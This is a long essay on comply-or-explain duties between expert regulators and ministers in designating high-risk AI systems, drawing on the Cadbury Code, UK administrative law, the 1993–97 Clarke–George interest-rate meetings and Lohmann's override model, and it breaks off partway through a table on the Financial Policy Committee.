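# Comply-or-explain duties between expert regulators and ministers in deciding which AI systems are high-risk

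## What a duty to comply or explain is, and why AI designation raises the question

A comply-or-explain duty obliges someone either to follow a recommendation or to give reasons for not following it. In government it usually binds a minister who receives recommendations from an expert body, meaning a regulator, agency or committee that gives technical advice. The minister makes the decision but must publish reasons if it differs materially from the advice. Governments have tried similar arrangements in interest-rate setting, medicines and online safety, where Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, advises on which services should carry extra duties and a minister makes the final decision. The question of whether to use such a duty arises again with artificial intelligence because, if a law puts stricter duties on "high-risk" AI systems, someone has to decide which systems those are.

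Suppose a country has such a law, and the law leaves the details open. The AI regulator studies software that screens job applications and advises that any product handling more than 10,000 applications a year should count as high-risk. The minister prefers a threshold of 100,000. The regulator has the engineers and test results, but the minister sits in Parliament and will have to defend the outcome there. The law has to settle whose threshold applies and whether the minister must give anyone reasons for rejecting the advice.

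### Fact and value in a threshold

The regulator and the minister are arguing over a designation, a legal decision that places a system, model, service or company in a category with extra duties or restrictions. A threshold is the figure that triggers a designation, such as a number of users or an amount of computation used in training. AI companies already set thresholds for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers whose safety policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra precautions. The British state has been slower to define thresholds. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth*, and the first was the lack of defined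 harms and risk thresholds.

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) distinguishes two tasks in deciding which AI systems are high-risk: assessing the risks and sorting systems into categories by risk. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which makes the first task look like measurement. The second requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and at what cost.

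A hypothetical example shows where the regulator's job ends and the minister's begins. Suppose 60 large products handle 40 million applications a year, and another 340, all between the two proposed thresholds, handle 10 million. If the duties cost each supplier £200,000 a year, the regulator's lower threshold costs an extra £68 million, or £6.80 for each additional application it covers. If the duties prevent one wrongful rejection per thousand applications, the lower threshold protects an extra 10,000 people a year at £6,800 each. An engineer or an economist could show any of these figures to be wrong, but testing the software can't settle whether £6,800 is a fair price to make small suppliers pay so that one more person gets a proper hearing.

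Ebers takes from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese four aims that a risk regulator might have: eliminate all risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or balance the reduction against the costs. The same numbers give a different threshold under each. Someone who would accept no risk at all would scrap the threshold and cover every product, or ban the lot. Someone who stopped only at unbearable cost would ask how many of the 340 could find £200,000 and stay in business. The minister's figure makes sense under the last aim, provided £6,800 looks too dear. This is why Ebers warns of "hidden policy choices" inside what appear to be measurements. (An industry association, CCIA Europe, supported the paper, which is worth knowing when Ebers argues that the benefits of AI should count in the sum. The distinction between assessing and sorting does not depend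 on it.)

The factual half of the question is also unsettled. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Rough (2026) reports continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government that is also struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

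The Commons committee thought that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. That seems right for deciding whether £6,800 is an acceptable price. But a minister who finds the price too high can avoid saying so by disputing the regulator's error rates instead, and few voters will be able to tell. Much of the value of a duty to explain is that it can make the minister say whether the disagreement is over the evidence or the price.

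### From company boards to ministers

Comply or explain comes from British company governance. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Investors had lost confidence in company accounts, and Cambridge Judge Business School, which hosts the committee's report, points to the sudden collapses of the wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck consortium, both of which had published healthy-looking figures. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) produced a Code of Best Practice for boards. According to the accountants' body ICAEW, many regard it as the first comply-or-explain governance code.

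The Stock Exchange intended to require each listed company to state whether it complied with the Code and give reasons for any area in which it did not, but compliance itself was voluntary. For example, a small company could explain that it had not yet found enough suitable outside directors. Auditors would review the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively, and the Exchange could censure a company that failed to make a statement. Shareholders would judge whether the reasons were adequate.

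Cadbury's committee chose this approach over a statute, arguing that a statute would set a minimum standard and tempt boards to follow the letter of the rules and neglect the spirit. It thought disclosure would let shareholders press for better practice while leaving companies some room to adapt to their circumstances. Companies also faced the threat of legislation, which the committee thought probable if they did not back the Code.

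Several of these supports are missing when the duty falls on a minister instead of a company. A shareholder who finds an explanation thin can sell the shares or vote against the directors, but a job applicant turned down by badly tested software must rely on Parliament, the next election or the courts. The Code was also a single standard for all listed companies, and the committee wanted even the small ones to comply fully eventually. A minister receives advice on a particular decision and may have a sound democratic reason to reject it, so a departure from the advice does not in itself show that anything has gone wrong. The minister must also explain a rule that will apply to other people, whereas a board explains how it runs its own company.

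Courts perform part of the role that the shareholders had. In judicial review, a court checks whether a public decision was lawful and properly reasoned, not whether it was the best one available. The British government's guide to the subject for civil servants is *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022). According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, Lady Simler said in a 2024 Privy Council judgment that the law imposes no general duty on all decision-makers to give reasons, though courts have found one in many circumstances where fairness to the person affected requires it. A legislature that wants reasons every time should therefore write that duty into law.

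English courts have gone further when a minister overrides another public body's findings, imposing something close to a comply-or-explain duty without using the name. *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, collects the cases. In *Bradley* (2008), the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had found maladministration in the government's handling of failed pension schemes, and the minister rejected the findings. The Court of Appeal held that the minister needed a reason for rejecting a finding, and that holding a different view, even a rational one, was not enough. In that year's annual report, the Ombudsman concluded that a minister must accept the findings or establish good reason for not doing so. The court did not make the findings binding, though, and teaching notes from Oxford University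 Press record that it left ministers to justify any refusal of the recommended remedy "in the parliamentary arena".

*Evans* (2015) bears more directly on the split between fact and value. A tribunal had ordered the release of letters from the then Prince Charles to ministers, and the Attorney General used a statutory veto to stop it. The Supreme Court quashed the veto by five to two, but the five disagreed about why. Lord Neuberger, with two others, held that a member of the executive could not overrule a court merely by taking a different view of the same facts and arguments. Lord Mance, with Lady Hale, accepted that a minister could weigh the competing interests differently, given "properly explained and solid reasons", but found that the Attorney General had also redone the tribunal's account of the facts without adequate explanation. On Lord Mance's approach, the minister in the hiring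 case would be fairly free to say that £6,800 is too much, but would need a real answer to the regulator's tests to say that the software makes fewer mistakes than the regulator found.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. *Evans* protected the decision of a judicial tribunal that had held a full hearing, and an advisory committee would probably get less deference. Risk assessment, which is most of what an AI regulator would do, is a harder case. In *Hindawi* (2011), a Parole Board case, the court treated findings of fact as hard to depart from but risk assessment as something on which responsible people can reasonably differ. Administrative Law Matters doubts that this distinction holds outside parole, since *Evans* itself depended on an evaluation.

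The courts have been clearer about what an explanation must contain. After Dover's council approved a development in the Kent Downs against its own officers' advice, the Supreme Court quashed the permission. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017), reasons required by law must leave no genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why. In another case, traders challenged a minister who had overruled a planning inspector. The Law Gazette noted of that case that a minister need not rebut an adviser paragraph by paragraph. But the minister had plainly disagreed with the inspector about whether certain safeguards were adequate, and had never said why. The judge called the key sentences little more than "bald assertions", in a passage that LexBlog quotes, and the traders won.

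### The parts of an arrangement

Two laws can both contain the words "comply or explain" and work quite differently. Eight features account for most of the difference.

| Part | The Cadbury Code, 1992 | What can vary when a minister decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The yearly reporting cycle | The minister asks, the expert body volunteers advice, or the statute sets a date |
| Who advises | One committee, through one Code for all | A regulator, a standing committee, or a panel the minister picks |
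| Whether the advice is public | Yes, from the outset | Before the decision, with it, later, or never |
| Who decides | The company's board | The minister, with or without Parliament's approval |
| What triggers an explanation | Any area of non-compliance | Any difference from the advice, or only a material one |
| By when | With the annual report and accounts | A fixed period, a vague one, or none |
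| To whom | Shareholders | Parliament, the expert body, the public, or the companies affected |
| Who can enforce it | The Stock Exchange | A court, a parliamentary committee, or nobody |

The trigger for the duty needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. A minister who sets a threshold of 100,000 when the regulator advised 10,000 has obviously departed from the advice. The departure is less obvious if the minister accepts 10,000 but exempts public employers, or does not act on the advice for two years. A duty that applies only when the minister "makes a decision" that departs from the advice does not cover that delay.

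Publishing the advice matters because it is hard to judge a statement of reasons, the explanation that must be published when a decision departs from the advice, without seeing both. Westminster practice is a mild example of how to set a deadline and an audience for a response. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ministers have two months to respond to a parliamentary committee's 20 recommendations on AI law. But the deadline rests on convention, and a committee that gets a poor answer can complain and summon witnesses but cannot set a decision aside.

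A regulator can also owe the duty, either to a minister who has made a recommendation or to another regulator. The same eight questions apply in these cases.

### Four alternatives

A comply-or-explain duty sits among four other ways of dividing the work, and British proposals from 2026 illustrate most of them.

The minister can decide alone, with no duty to take advice or respond to it. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill come close to this. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ministers could order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier on national security grounds without first publicly designating the supplier as a risk. The public notice would have to name the company receiving the order, but could leave out the supplier. There may be good reasons for secrecy in such cases, but it leaves outsiders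 with very little to check.

A duty to consult goes further, since the minister must ask for views and consider the replies, but need not answer each one or justify departing from them. In October the government tabled an AI amendment to the same bill, and Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation (detailed rules made under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that the clause gives government "very broad discretion" over AI developers and leaves Parliament hardly any time to examine it. Consulting industry later would not meet that objection, because ministers would keep the discretion.

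Alternatively, the regulator could decide which AI systems are high-risk. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair asked for a single AI regulator that would set policy as well as enforce it. This would give the decision to the people who know most about the systems, but it would also leave the £6,800 question to unelected officials.

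Finally, the statute itself can define which AI systems are high-risk, as the EU's AI Act largely does with its risk categories. Companies then know whether their systems are covered, and a minister cannot change the definition under pressure. But if the definition turns out to be wrong, correcting it may take another Act.

### Three tests

The criteria for comparing all these arrangements are accountability, capture and speed, and each must be defined precisely enough that a case can fail it.

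An arrangement passes the accountability test if an outsider can identify who made the decision, read the advice alongside the reasons, and complain to a body with power over whoever decided. When an arrangement fails, the minister often says the experts required the decision, while the experts say they only advised. The power to act on a complaint matters even when nobody uses it. *From Wednesbury Unreasonableness to Accountability for Reasonableness* (2017), an article on the rationing of treatment in the National Health Service, argues that closer scrutiny by the courts pushed health authorities to make better-informed decisions, partly because they wanted to avoid judicial review.

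Capture means bending a decision, or the advice behind it, towards the interests of the regulated industry. When a politician does this, it is political capture. The test is whether either could happen without leaving a trace, which depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the advisers, who sees their drafts, and whether departures from their advice keep going the same way. Much also depends on how much a decision-maker stands to lose, in reputation, time or legal risk, by departing from advice. Publishing reasons increases that potential loss. According to New Law Journal's *Judicial review* (2010), a court can quash a decision if the published reasoning contains a factual error that might have changed the outcome, and it may also look at what ministers told Parliament. If a minister has almost nothing to lose by overriding advice, lobbying the minister is enough. If the minister has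 a great deal to lose, the adviser decides in practice, and a minister who wants a different answer has a strong reason to look for different advisers.

Any measure of speed has to cover the whole path from new evidence to advice, decision and legal force, including time for litigation. How fast the process needs to be depends on how quickly the regulated technology changes, so a two-year process might suit one technology and be useless for another. It also matters whether anyone has a duty to review the threshold. Cadbury's committee took about eighteen months to write its Code, and it asked its sponsors to appoint a successor by June 1995 to see whether the Code needed updating. A new code replaced it in 1998, as Lexis Web's *Codes of Practice* records. Company boards could wait that long, but the Commons committee thought AI models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage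 the risks, and it wanted regulation to become much more flexible.

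## UK interest rates, 1993 to 1997: the Chancellor decides and the Governor's advice is published

From the middle of 1993 until the general election of May 1997, Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), met Eddie George, the Governor of the Bank of England, once a month to discuss interest rates. George advised on the base rate, the official interest rate that influences borrowing costs, and Clarke decided. From April 1994 the public could read what each had argued about six weeks after the meeting. The press called the meetings the Ken and Eddie Show. Their public disagreements were about a single number, and the economy's later performance gave some evidence about who had been right.

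A central banker's view was worth having on the record because a Chancellor could be tempted to cut interest rates for short-term political gain. Lower rates encourage people to borrow and spend fairly soon, but take about two years to affect inflation. A Chancellor with an election a year away could therefore benefit from the extra spending before the vote, while most of the inflation would come after it. Economists have argued since the 1970s, as Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) recount, that this delay tempts governments to stimulate output through surprise inflation, particularly ahead of elections.

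### How the meetings worked

In September 1992 the pound fell out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had tied it to other European currencies, and the government lost its most visible commitment to low inflation. Norman Lamont, Clarke's predecessor, replaced that commitment with a target of keeping inflation between 1 and 4 per cent and bringing it to 2.5 per cent or less by the end of the Parliament. *Part VI. United Kingdom* (Mishkin and Posen, 1997), a case study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how the government then built up the Bank of England's role as a public adviser.

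The monthly meetings became formal in February 1993, when the Bank also published its first Inflation Report, a quarterly forecast. After August 1993 the Treasury saw the report only in its final form, so it could not suggest changes. Clarke promised George never to censor it, but kept the right to say he disagreed. From November 1993 the Bank chose the day to carry out any rate change Clarke ordered, provided it acted before the next meeting. It also issued a press release giving the reason for the change.

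Publishing the minutes was the last step. In an answer printed in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Clarke accepted a select committee's recommendation to publish them after a delay. He released the minutes of the first three meetings of 1994 at once and promised to release each later set about two weeks after the following meeting. Until then the delay had been thirty years. When a peer asked in 1996 why even a six-week delay was necessary, a minister replied that earlier publication would complicate the short-term conduct of policy (Hansard 1996).

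The published record showed when Clarke and the Governor disagreed, but no statute required Clarke to explain why. He published voluntarily, and a later Chancellor could have stopped. *What comes after the Ken and Eddie Show?* (Fay, 1997) notes that the 1946 Act that nationalised the Bank gave the Treasury the right to tell the Bank what to do after consulting it. Clarke did not have to answer the Bank's forecast either. Mishkin and Posen point out that he had to report only the reasoning he chose to reveal at the meetings.

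Accounts differ on how much the minutes revealed. Coyle (1995), in *Chancellor and Governor's clash over interest rates goes public*, found one set surprisingly frank and wrote that it had finally convinced the financial markets that nobody doctored the minutes before publication. But *Inter-organisational Distrust and the Political Economy of Central Bank Independence in the UK* (Buller and Whisker, 2020) quotes a senior Bank official of the period who called the minutes "pretty anodyne actually" and said the minute-takers had learnt to write fairly meaningless ones. Outsiders could at least learn which rate George had wanted and his main argument for it, which was much more than they had learnt before.

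### Three disagreements, 1994 to 1996

In February 1994 the base rate was 5.5 per cent and Clarke wanted to cut it by half a point. George said he could not agree to that, and conceded a quarter-point cut, to 5.25 per cent, although he had "strongly advised against" it. The Independent's *Bank wins victory for openness* (1994) reported these details from the minutes published that April. George thought a cut would risk higher inflation and some loss of credibility. Clarke thought his previous cut, of half a point just before the Budget, had been too cautious.

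George was right about growth. He had expected it to exceed 3 per cent soon without a cut, and it went above 4 per cent. In September 1994 Clarke raised the rate by half a point on George's advice, and two more rises took it to 6.75 per cent by February 1995. George was less clearly right about inflation, which fell to 2 per cent in September and October 1994, its lowest for 27 years. Clarke was raising rates to prevent future inflation, and nobody can know how much there would have been without the rises.

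The two men also tended to look at different evidence. In July 1994 George argued from the Bank's forecast for 1996 that rates would have to rise before very long. Clarke replied that there was a danger in settling a plan too far ahead and not looking at the evidence as it unfolded. Mishkin and Posen find the same difference in later meetings, where the discussion focused on the latest monthly figures and barely covered the reasoning behind the Bank's two-year forecast.

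The second dispute began on 5 May 1995, when George advised raising the rate from 6.75 to 7.25 per cent. The pound had fallen by 4.7 per cent in three months, which made imports more expensive, and he warned that without a rise, inflation would still be in the upper half of the target range in the spring of 1997. He also feared a quick loss of credibility in the markets. Clarke thought the decision was finely balanced, but he held the rate because he saw growth already slowing to a sustainable pace with little sign of inflationary pressure. On credibility, he answered that he was judging all the economic data, not market expectations.

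Clarke summoned the press straight after the meeting, without George, and described some of the Governor's reasons as well as his own. The minutes would not have revealed the split for another six weeks, but the Bank's next Inflation Report was due within days and would have exposed it. Mishkin and Posen suspect Clarke had decided that "the best defense was a good offense".

Statisticians then revised growth down, and new figures for housing and manufacturing were weak, which supported Clarke's position. By September George acknowledged that the Bank had stopped pressing for a rise before the summer break. In the same account, though, he said the Bank still thought it would probably miss the inflation target without one. From December Clarke made four quarter-point cuts, and George agreed with the first three.

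The fourth cut was the third dispute. On 5 June 1996 the rate was 6 per cent and George advised leaving it there. Consumer demand already looked set to accelerate, and he argued that a cut made to guard against a short-term slowdown would only add to inflation later if the slowdown never came. Clarke cut to 5.75 per cent. According to The Independent's *Governor opposed Chancellor's interest rate cut*, he held that costs were under little pressure, that a quarter of a point was too small to do much harm, and that he could raise the rate again if demand grew too strongly. (The newspaper described this as the first cut that George had opposed, which is true only if his grudging quarter-point of February 1994 counts as consent.)

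In August the Bank published a forecast that inflation would rise above 2.5 per cent, partly because of the lower interest rates. George pressed for an increase at that month's meeting and those that followed. On 30 October Clarke raised the rate back to 6 per cent.

### Who was right, and by what standard

A few days later the economist Gavyn Davies, who had been one of the Chancellor's panel of outside advisers, reviewed the disagreements in a newspaper column, *Governor leads Chancellor by two goals to one* (Davies, 1996). He judged that George had been right in February 1994 and June 1996, and Clarke in the summer of 1995. He noticed that most people thought Clarke had generally been right, and that the press criticised the Governor more for his mistakes. Nobody, he wrote, had pointed out that the October rise was a tacit admission that the June cut had been wrong.

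Davies reluctantly conceded that Clarke had won the 1995 disagreement. Clarke had been right about economic activity. But he had asked the Bank whether the odds of hitting 2.5 per cent inflation over the next 18 to 24 months were better than even, and George had said they were not. Inflation was still well above 2.5 per cent eighteen months later, so George's answer had not been far wrong.

Davies suspected that the public favoured Clarke because few people truly shared the inflation target, or would give up any output to reach it. Someone who cares mainly about jobs will score the summer of 1995 as an easy win for the Chancellor, while someone who takes the target literally may give it to the Governor. Davies admitted that his scoring was subjective, and three disputes are too few to show who was the better forecaster. But since the score depends on the goal, it matters to know what a minister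 was aiming at when rejecting advice.

The minutes did not establish why Clarke refused the Governor's advice. He presented his refusals as different readings of the economy, and he may have meant it. Alan Budd, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told Buller and Whisker that Clarke believed he was better than the Bank at economics as well as politics. Yet Clarke's own forecast, unlike the Bank's, stayed largely private. Mishkin and Posen conclude that nobody could tell whether he doubted the Bank's growth figures in May 1995 or was willing to risk more inflation for more growth. A Chancellor who cared less about the target than he claimed could conceal that by disputing the forecasts, much as the minister in the hiring-software example could by disputing the error rates.

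A proper duty to explain might have forced Clarke to choose, but Mishkin and Posen weren't sure it would have been worth it. They feared that a point-by-point rebuttal of the Inflation Report would damage confidence in the Bank's forecasting. They also didn't want interest-rate policy to become a forecasting contest between the Bank and the Chancellor. A narrower duty, such as requiring the Chancellor to state only his expected inflation rate and whether he accepted missing the target, would avoid some of these problems.

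When publication began, Davies predicted that Chancellors would find it increasingly difficult to overrule Governors. In 1996 he thought the October rate rise supported this, since with an election coming Clarke could otherwise easily have done nothing. Budd did not know whether Clarke "ever changed his mind as a result" of the meetings themselves. The two views are compatible, because a Chancellor who is unpersuaded by the Governor may still follow his advice to avoid another public row.

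There is also some statistical evidence that disagreement was costly. In *The Cost of Political Intervention in Monetary Policy*, Cobham, Papadopoulos and Zis (2004) built an index of how far the Chancellor and Governor agreed, and compared it with the gap between British and German long-term interest rates. Lenders want a higher rate from a country they do not trust to control inflation, so the gap is a rough measure of credibility. They found that this gap was systematically related to the index, but the gap with American rates was not, which they attributed to inflation scares in the United States. The evidence is moderate, since only one of the two comparisons gave a clear result. The cost it points to fell on everyone who paid long-term British interest rates, so Clarke would have felt only part of it.

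### Refusals before the election

The October rise did not satisfy George. In February 1997 Clarke refused for the third month in a row to raise rates from 6 to 6.25 per cent, and announced this on a morning radio programme, which offended senior people at the Bank. The Bank was forecasting inflation of around 3 per cent in two years' time, half a point above the target. According to Fay, many of Clarke's own Treasury advisers also thought a small rise desirable. The case for a rise was less clear because the strong pound was already holding down import prices.

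*The Ken and Eddie show goes on tour* (Coyle, 1997) reported on Clarke and George's April 1997 meeting in Nottingham. George had apparently advised an interest rate increase every month since November, and most economists expected Clarke to refuse again because the election was so close. Clarke might have defended each refusal on its merits, but a series of refusals that all suited a government facing an election looks more like political capture than any single one does.

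The six-week lag in publishing the minutes also mattered at the 1997 election. The minutes of the March meeting came out on 23 April (Hansard, 1997), about a week before polling day, and those of the April meeting were not due until the end of May. Voters knew from the press roughly what the Chancellor and the Governor thought, but they could not read the Chancellor's most recent reasons before voting on whether to keep him in office.

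In January 1997 a Treasury minister was still telling the Commons that the existing arrangements, including the published minutes, were fully capable of meeting the inflation targets (Hansard, 1997). The Treasury took much the same line in private. One Bank official told Buller and Whisker that whenever officials raised independence, the Treasury replied that they had their forum and did not need independence.

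### The decision moves to the Bank

On 6 May 1997, days after Labour won the election, Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, raised the base rate to 6.25 per cent and announced that the Bank would set it from then on. A new Monetary Policy Committee would decide by vote, with five places for senior Bank officials and four for outside economists appointed by the government. A Treasury minister promised that the minutes would show how each member voted and attribute the reasons for any dissent (Hansard, 1997). Coyle reported, with some disappointment, that all six members present at the first meeting agreed on a modest rise.

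Brown kept the power to set the inflation target, 2.5 per cent, and gave the Bank the power to set interest rates. George thought this was exactly right. The minutes of a Bank directors' meeting the next day, published in the Bank of England's *A Court of Directors at the Bank* (1997), record his view that setting the target was a political responsibility and meeting it was the technical part. Under Clarke, one person had made both choices, so a disagreement about the target could look like a disagreement about the forecast. Now a government that wanted more inflation would have to publicly change the target or publicly overrule the Bank.

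The duty to explain also changed direction. If inflation was more than one percentage point above or below the target, the committee had to write the Chancellor an open letter, which nobody had been required to do under Clarke. The letter had to explain why this had happened, what the committee would do about it and when inflation would return to target.

### The reserve powers that remain

The British government kept a reserve power over interest rates in section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, which was still in force in the version current to May 2025. After consulting the Governor, the Treasury may by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The order takes effect at once, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any event.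 Long parliamentary breaks do not count towards the 28 days. While the order is in force, it suspends the Bank's statutory objectives, the first of which is price stability.

The Act does not define extreme economic circumstances, and section 19 does not require the Treasury to publish reasons. The need for approval by both Houses partly makes up for this, because ministers would have to make a case to get it. George told the directors that what mattered was that a government using the power would have to account for doing so. He thought its use was a pretty remote possibility. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020) lists the section 19 power as one of four the Treasury has to direct the Bank. The 1998 Act excluded monetary policy from the general power in the 1946 Act, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for financial stability, has separate arrangements.

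Australia has an older power for settling differences of opinion between the government and the Reserve Bank. It was nearly abolished but remains in section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, as in force from March 2025. The Treasurer and the relevant board must first try to agree. If they can't, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement, and the government can then have the policy settled by a formal order. The order goes before Parliament with a statement from each side. On paper, this is much closer to a comply-or-explain duty than anything that bound Clarke.

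An independent review had recommended removing ministers' power to override the central bank. The Nightly's *Reserve Bank* reported the review's argument that keeping the power would undermine the bank's credibility. The government's original bill would have repealed it, but the government agreed to keep it to get the bill through the Senate in November 2024. During the negotiations, the Greens had called on ministers to force the bank to start cutting rates, according to AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*. Ministers declined, but the episode supports part of the review's concern, since an override gives people something to lobby for.

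No Australian government has ever used the power, which dates from 1945. According to Desi Australia (2025), several have considered using it, but each time the government or the bank backed down, or the two compromised. The power may have no effect, or the bank may sometimes have set a different rate from the one it preferred because both sides knew the power was there.

### Lohmann's model of the unused override

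The economist Susanne Lohmann had worked out the second possibility in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). If workers and employers know that a government is tempted to create surprise inflation, they build the expected inflation into wages, and the country gets higher prices with no extra output. Kenneth Rogoff had suggested in 1985 that the government should therefore appoint a "conservative" independent central banker, one who minds inflation more than society does. This lowers average inflation, but such a banker does too little to protect output and jobs when a large shock hits the economy, which is the problem Lohmann started from.

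Lohmann's answer was to keep the conservative banker and let the government overrule the bank at a fixed cost. The order of events matters:

1. The government appoints the banker and fixes the cost of overruling.
2. People form their expectations of inflation and agree wages.
3. A shock hits the economy.
4. The banker sets policy.
5. The government either accepts the policy, or pays the cost and sets its own.

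In the model, the government overrules the banker only if it would gain more from its own policy than it would lose by overruling him. After a small shock, the two want nearly the same policy, so overruling isn't worthwhile and the banker can set the policy he prefers. After an extreme shock, they want very different policies, and the government would overrule him if he did the same. The banker expects this and would rather compromise than lose the decision, so he moves towards the government's preferred policy just far enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile. The government therefore changes the policy without having to overrule him.

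In a simplified version that leaves out the effect on expectations, a shock of size *s* makes the government want to cut interest rates by *as*, while the banker wants a smaller cut of *bs*. The government's loss is the square of the gap between the cut it wants and the cut it gets, plus *c* if it overrules the banker. If the banker insists on *bs*, the government will overrule him once (*a* − *b*)²*s*² is greater than *c*. He therefore cuts by *bs* for shocks up to √*c*/(*a* − *b*). For larger shocks he gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, and cuts by *as* − √*c*. Each further unit of shock then moves the rate by *a*, as much as the government would want, instead of by *b*.

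George described something similar to his directors in May 1997. He said that after a very large external shock, such as the oil-price rises of the early 1970s, it would be sensible to let the first effect on prices pass through, and that the Bank itself would recommend this to the government. Ministers have little reason to overrule a Governor who makes that recommendation first.

In Lohmann's model, society does better with a conservative central banker whom the government can overrule, at the right penalty to itself, than with a fully independent banker, whether the independent one is conservative or shares society's preferences. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that this result requires the government to choose a banker with exactly the right preferences and set exactly the right penalty, which no government can do. People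 must also believe that the government would overrule the banker after an extreme shock and at no other time. Since nobody can say exactly what counts as "extreme economic circumstances", an opportunistic government may claim them whenever it likes. Mihov and Sibert prefer a committee whose members serve overlapping terms, with no override. In their model, new members who secretly favour inflation vote against it at first to build a reputation, but they stop doing so when a shock is large enough.

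### A worked example with user thresholds

The same reasoning applies to a minister who sets a threshold after receiving expert advice. The following illustration is not Lohmann's, and its numbers are unrelated to the thresholds that British law sets for online services.

Suppose a law puts extra duties on any online service with more than a certain number of users. The minister's ideal threshold is 12 million. The adviser's is 7 million, which would bring in more services. The adviser publishes a figure, and the minister either adopts it or sets 12 million instead. If the advice is *d* million away from 12 million, adopting it makes the minister worse off by *d*². The gap is squared because the minister minds a threshold far from the ideal much more than one slightly off it. Departing from the advice carries an override penalty, *c*, which covers the bad press, the lost time and the risk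 of a court case. The minister departs if *d*² is greater than *c*, and otherwise follows the advice.

Let *c* be 9. If the adviser proposes 7 million, *d* is 5, so the minister gains 25 by departing from the advice, loses 9, and sets 12 million. The adviser would do better to propose 9 million. Then *d* is 3, the minister would gain 9 and lose 9 by departing, and the minister follows the advice. If *c* is 25, the adviser can safely propose 7 million, because the minister would gain 25 and lose 25 by departing.

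A captured adviser might instead want a threshold of 20 million because the industry would like most services left out. With *c* at 25, the minister will accept any figure within 5 million of 12 million, so this adviser proposes 17 million and gets it.

| Threshold the adviser really wants | Override cost, *c* | Published advice | Minister's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 9 | 9 million | 9 million |
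| 7 million | 25 | 7 million | 7 million |
| 20 million | 9 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 20 million | 25 | 17 million | 17 million |

The minister follows the advice in every row, so a count of departures would find none. Yet in the first row the adviser has given up 2 million of the 5 million that separated the two sides, and the public record does not show this. A low number of departures therefore does not prove that advice is independent. An outsider would need to see what the adviser thought before it guessed what the minister would accept, for example in an early draft or in the underlying risk estimates.

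Clarke and George's record has the same problem. George agreed with the cuts of December 1995, January 1996 and March 1996, so those months count as harmony. But in September 1995 he had stopped pressing for a rise while still thinking that the target would probably be missed without one. The weaker figures may have made him less certain, or he may have seen no point in asking again, and his published words fit either explanation.

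Real advisers do not always adjust their advice to what the minister will accept. In the winter of 1996–97 George kept recommending a rate rise that almost everyone expected Clarke to refuse, which an adviser in the example would never do. Publication probably helps to explain why. George had his own reputation to protect, and once the minutes were public he could gain from having given the right advice even if Clarke ignored it. An adviser whose advice stays secret does not have this reason to persist.

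The table also shows that a high penalty for overriding advice protects bad advice as well as good. Raising *c* from 9 to 25 lets the first adviser move the threshold from 9 million to 7 million, but it also lets the captured adviser move it from 15 million to 17 million. In the second case, the minister wanted 12 million but signs a rule that suits the industry better, because departing from expert advice has become so difficult. A duty to give reasons could soften this if it made bad advice easier to reject than good advice. A minister who can point to the adviser's mistake should have less to fear from the press and the courts than one who can't.

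The harder it is for a minister to depart from expert advice, the more it matters who appoints the experts and for how long. The Bank's directors recognised this the day after Brown's announcement. Brown had first wanted two-year terms for the outside members of the Monetary Policy Committee, and George had argued for four. The result was renewable three-year terms. One director, Mrs Heaton, objected that short terms would make it much easier for a new government to change the committee's membership and bring the Bank closer to its own preferences. The government could no longer overrule the Bank without going to Parliament, but it could still wait for a vacancy and appoint someone who shared its views.

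## Financial stability in the UK: who must answer recommendations, and who designates critical technology suppliers

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks that could damage much of the financial system at once, such as too much mortgage debt or too many banks relying on the same computing supplier. It took its present form in April 2013, as part of the reforms after the financial crisis. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve voting members: six Bank executives, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and five outsiders. A Treasury official attends but has no vote.

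The Committee works mostly through the FCA, which polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Committee can give them binding directions, but only to use tools that the Treasury has prescribed and Parliament has approved. On other matters it makes recommendations. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which wrote the Committee into the Bank of England Act 1998, the duty to answer a recommendation depends on who makes it, who receives it and what it covers.

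| Section of the 1998 Act | Who recommends | Who receives it | Duty to answer | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
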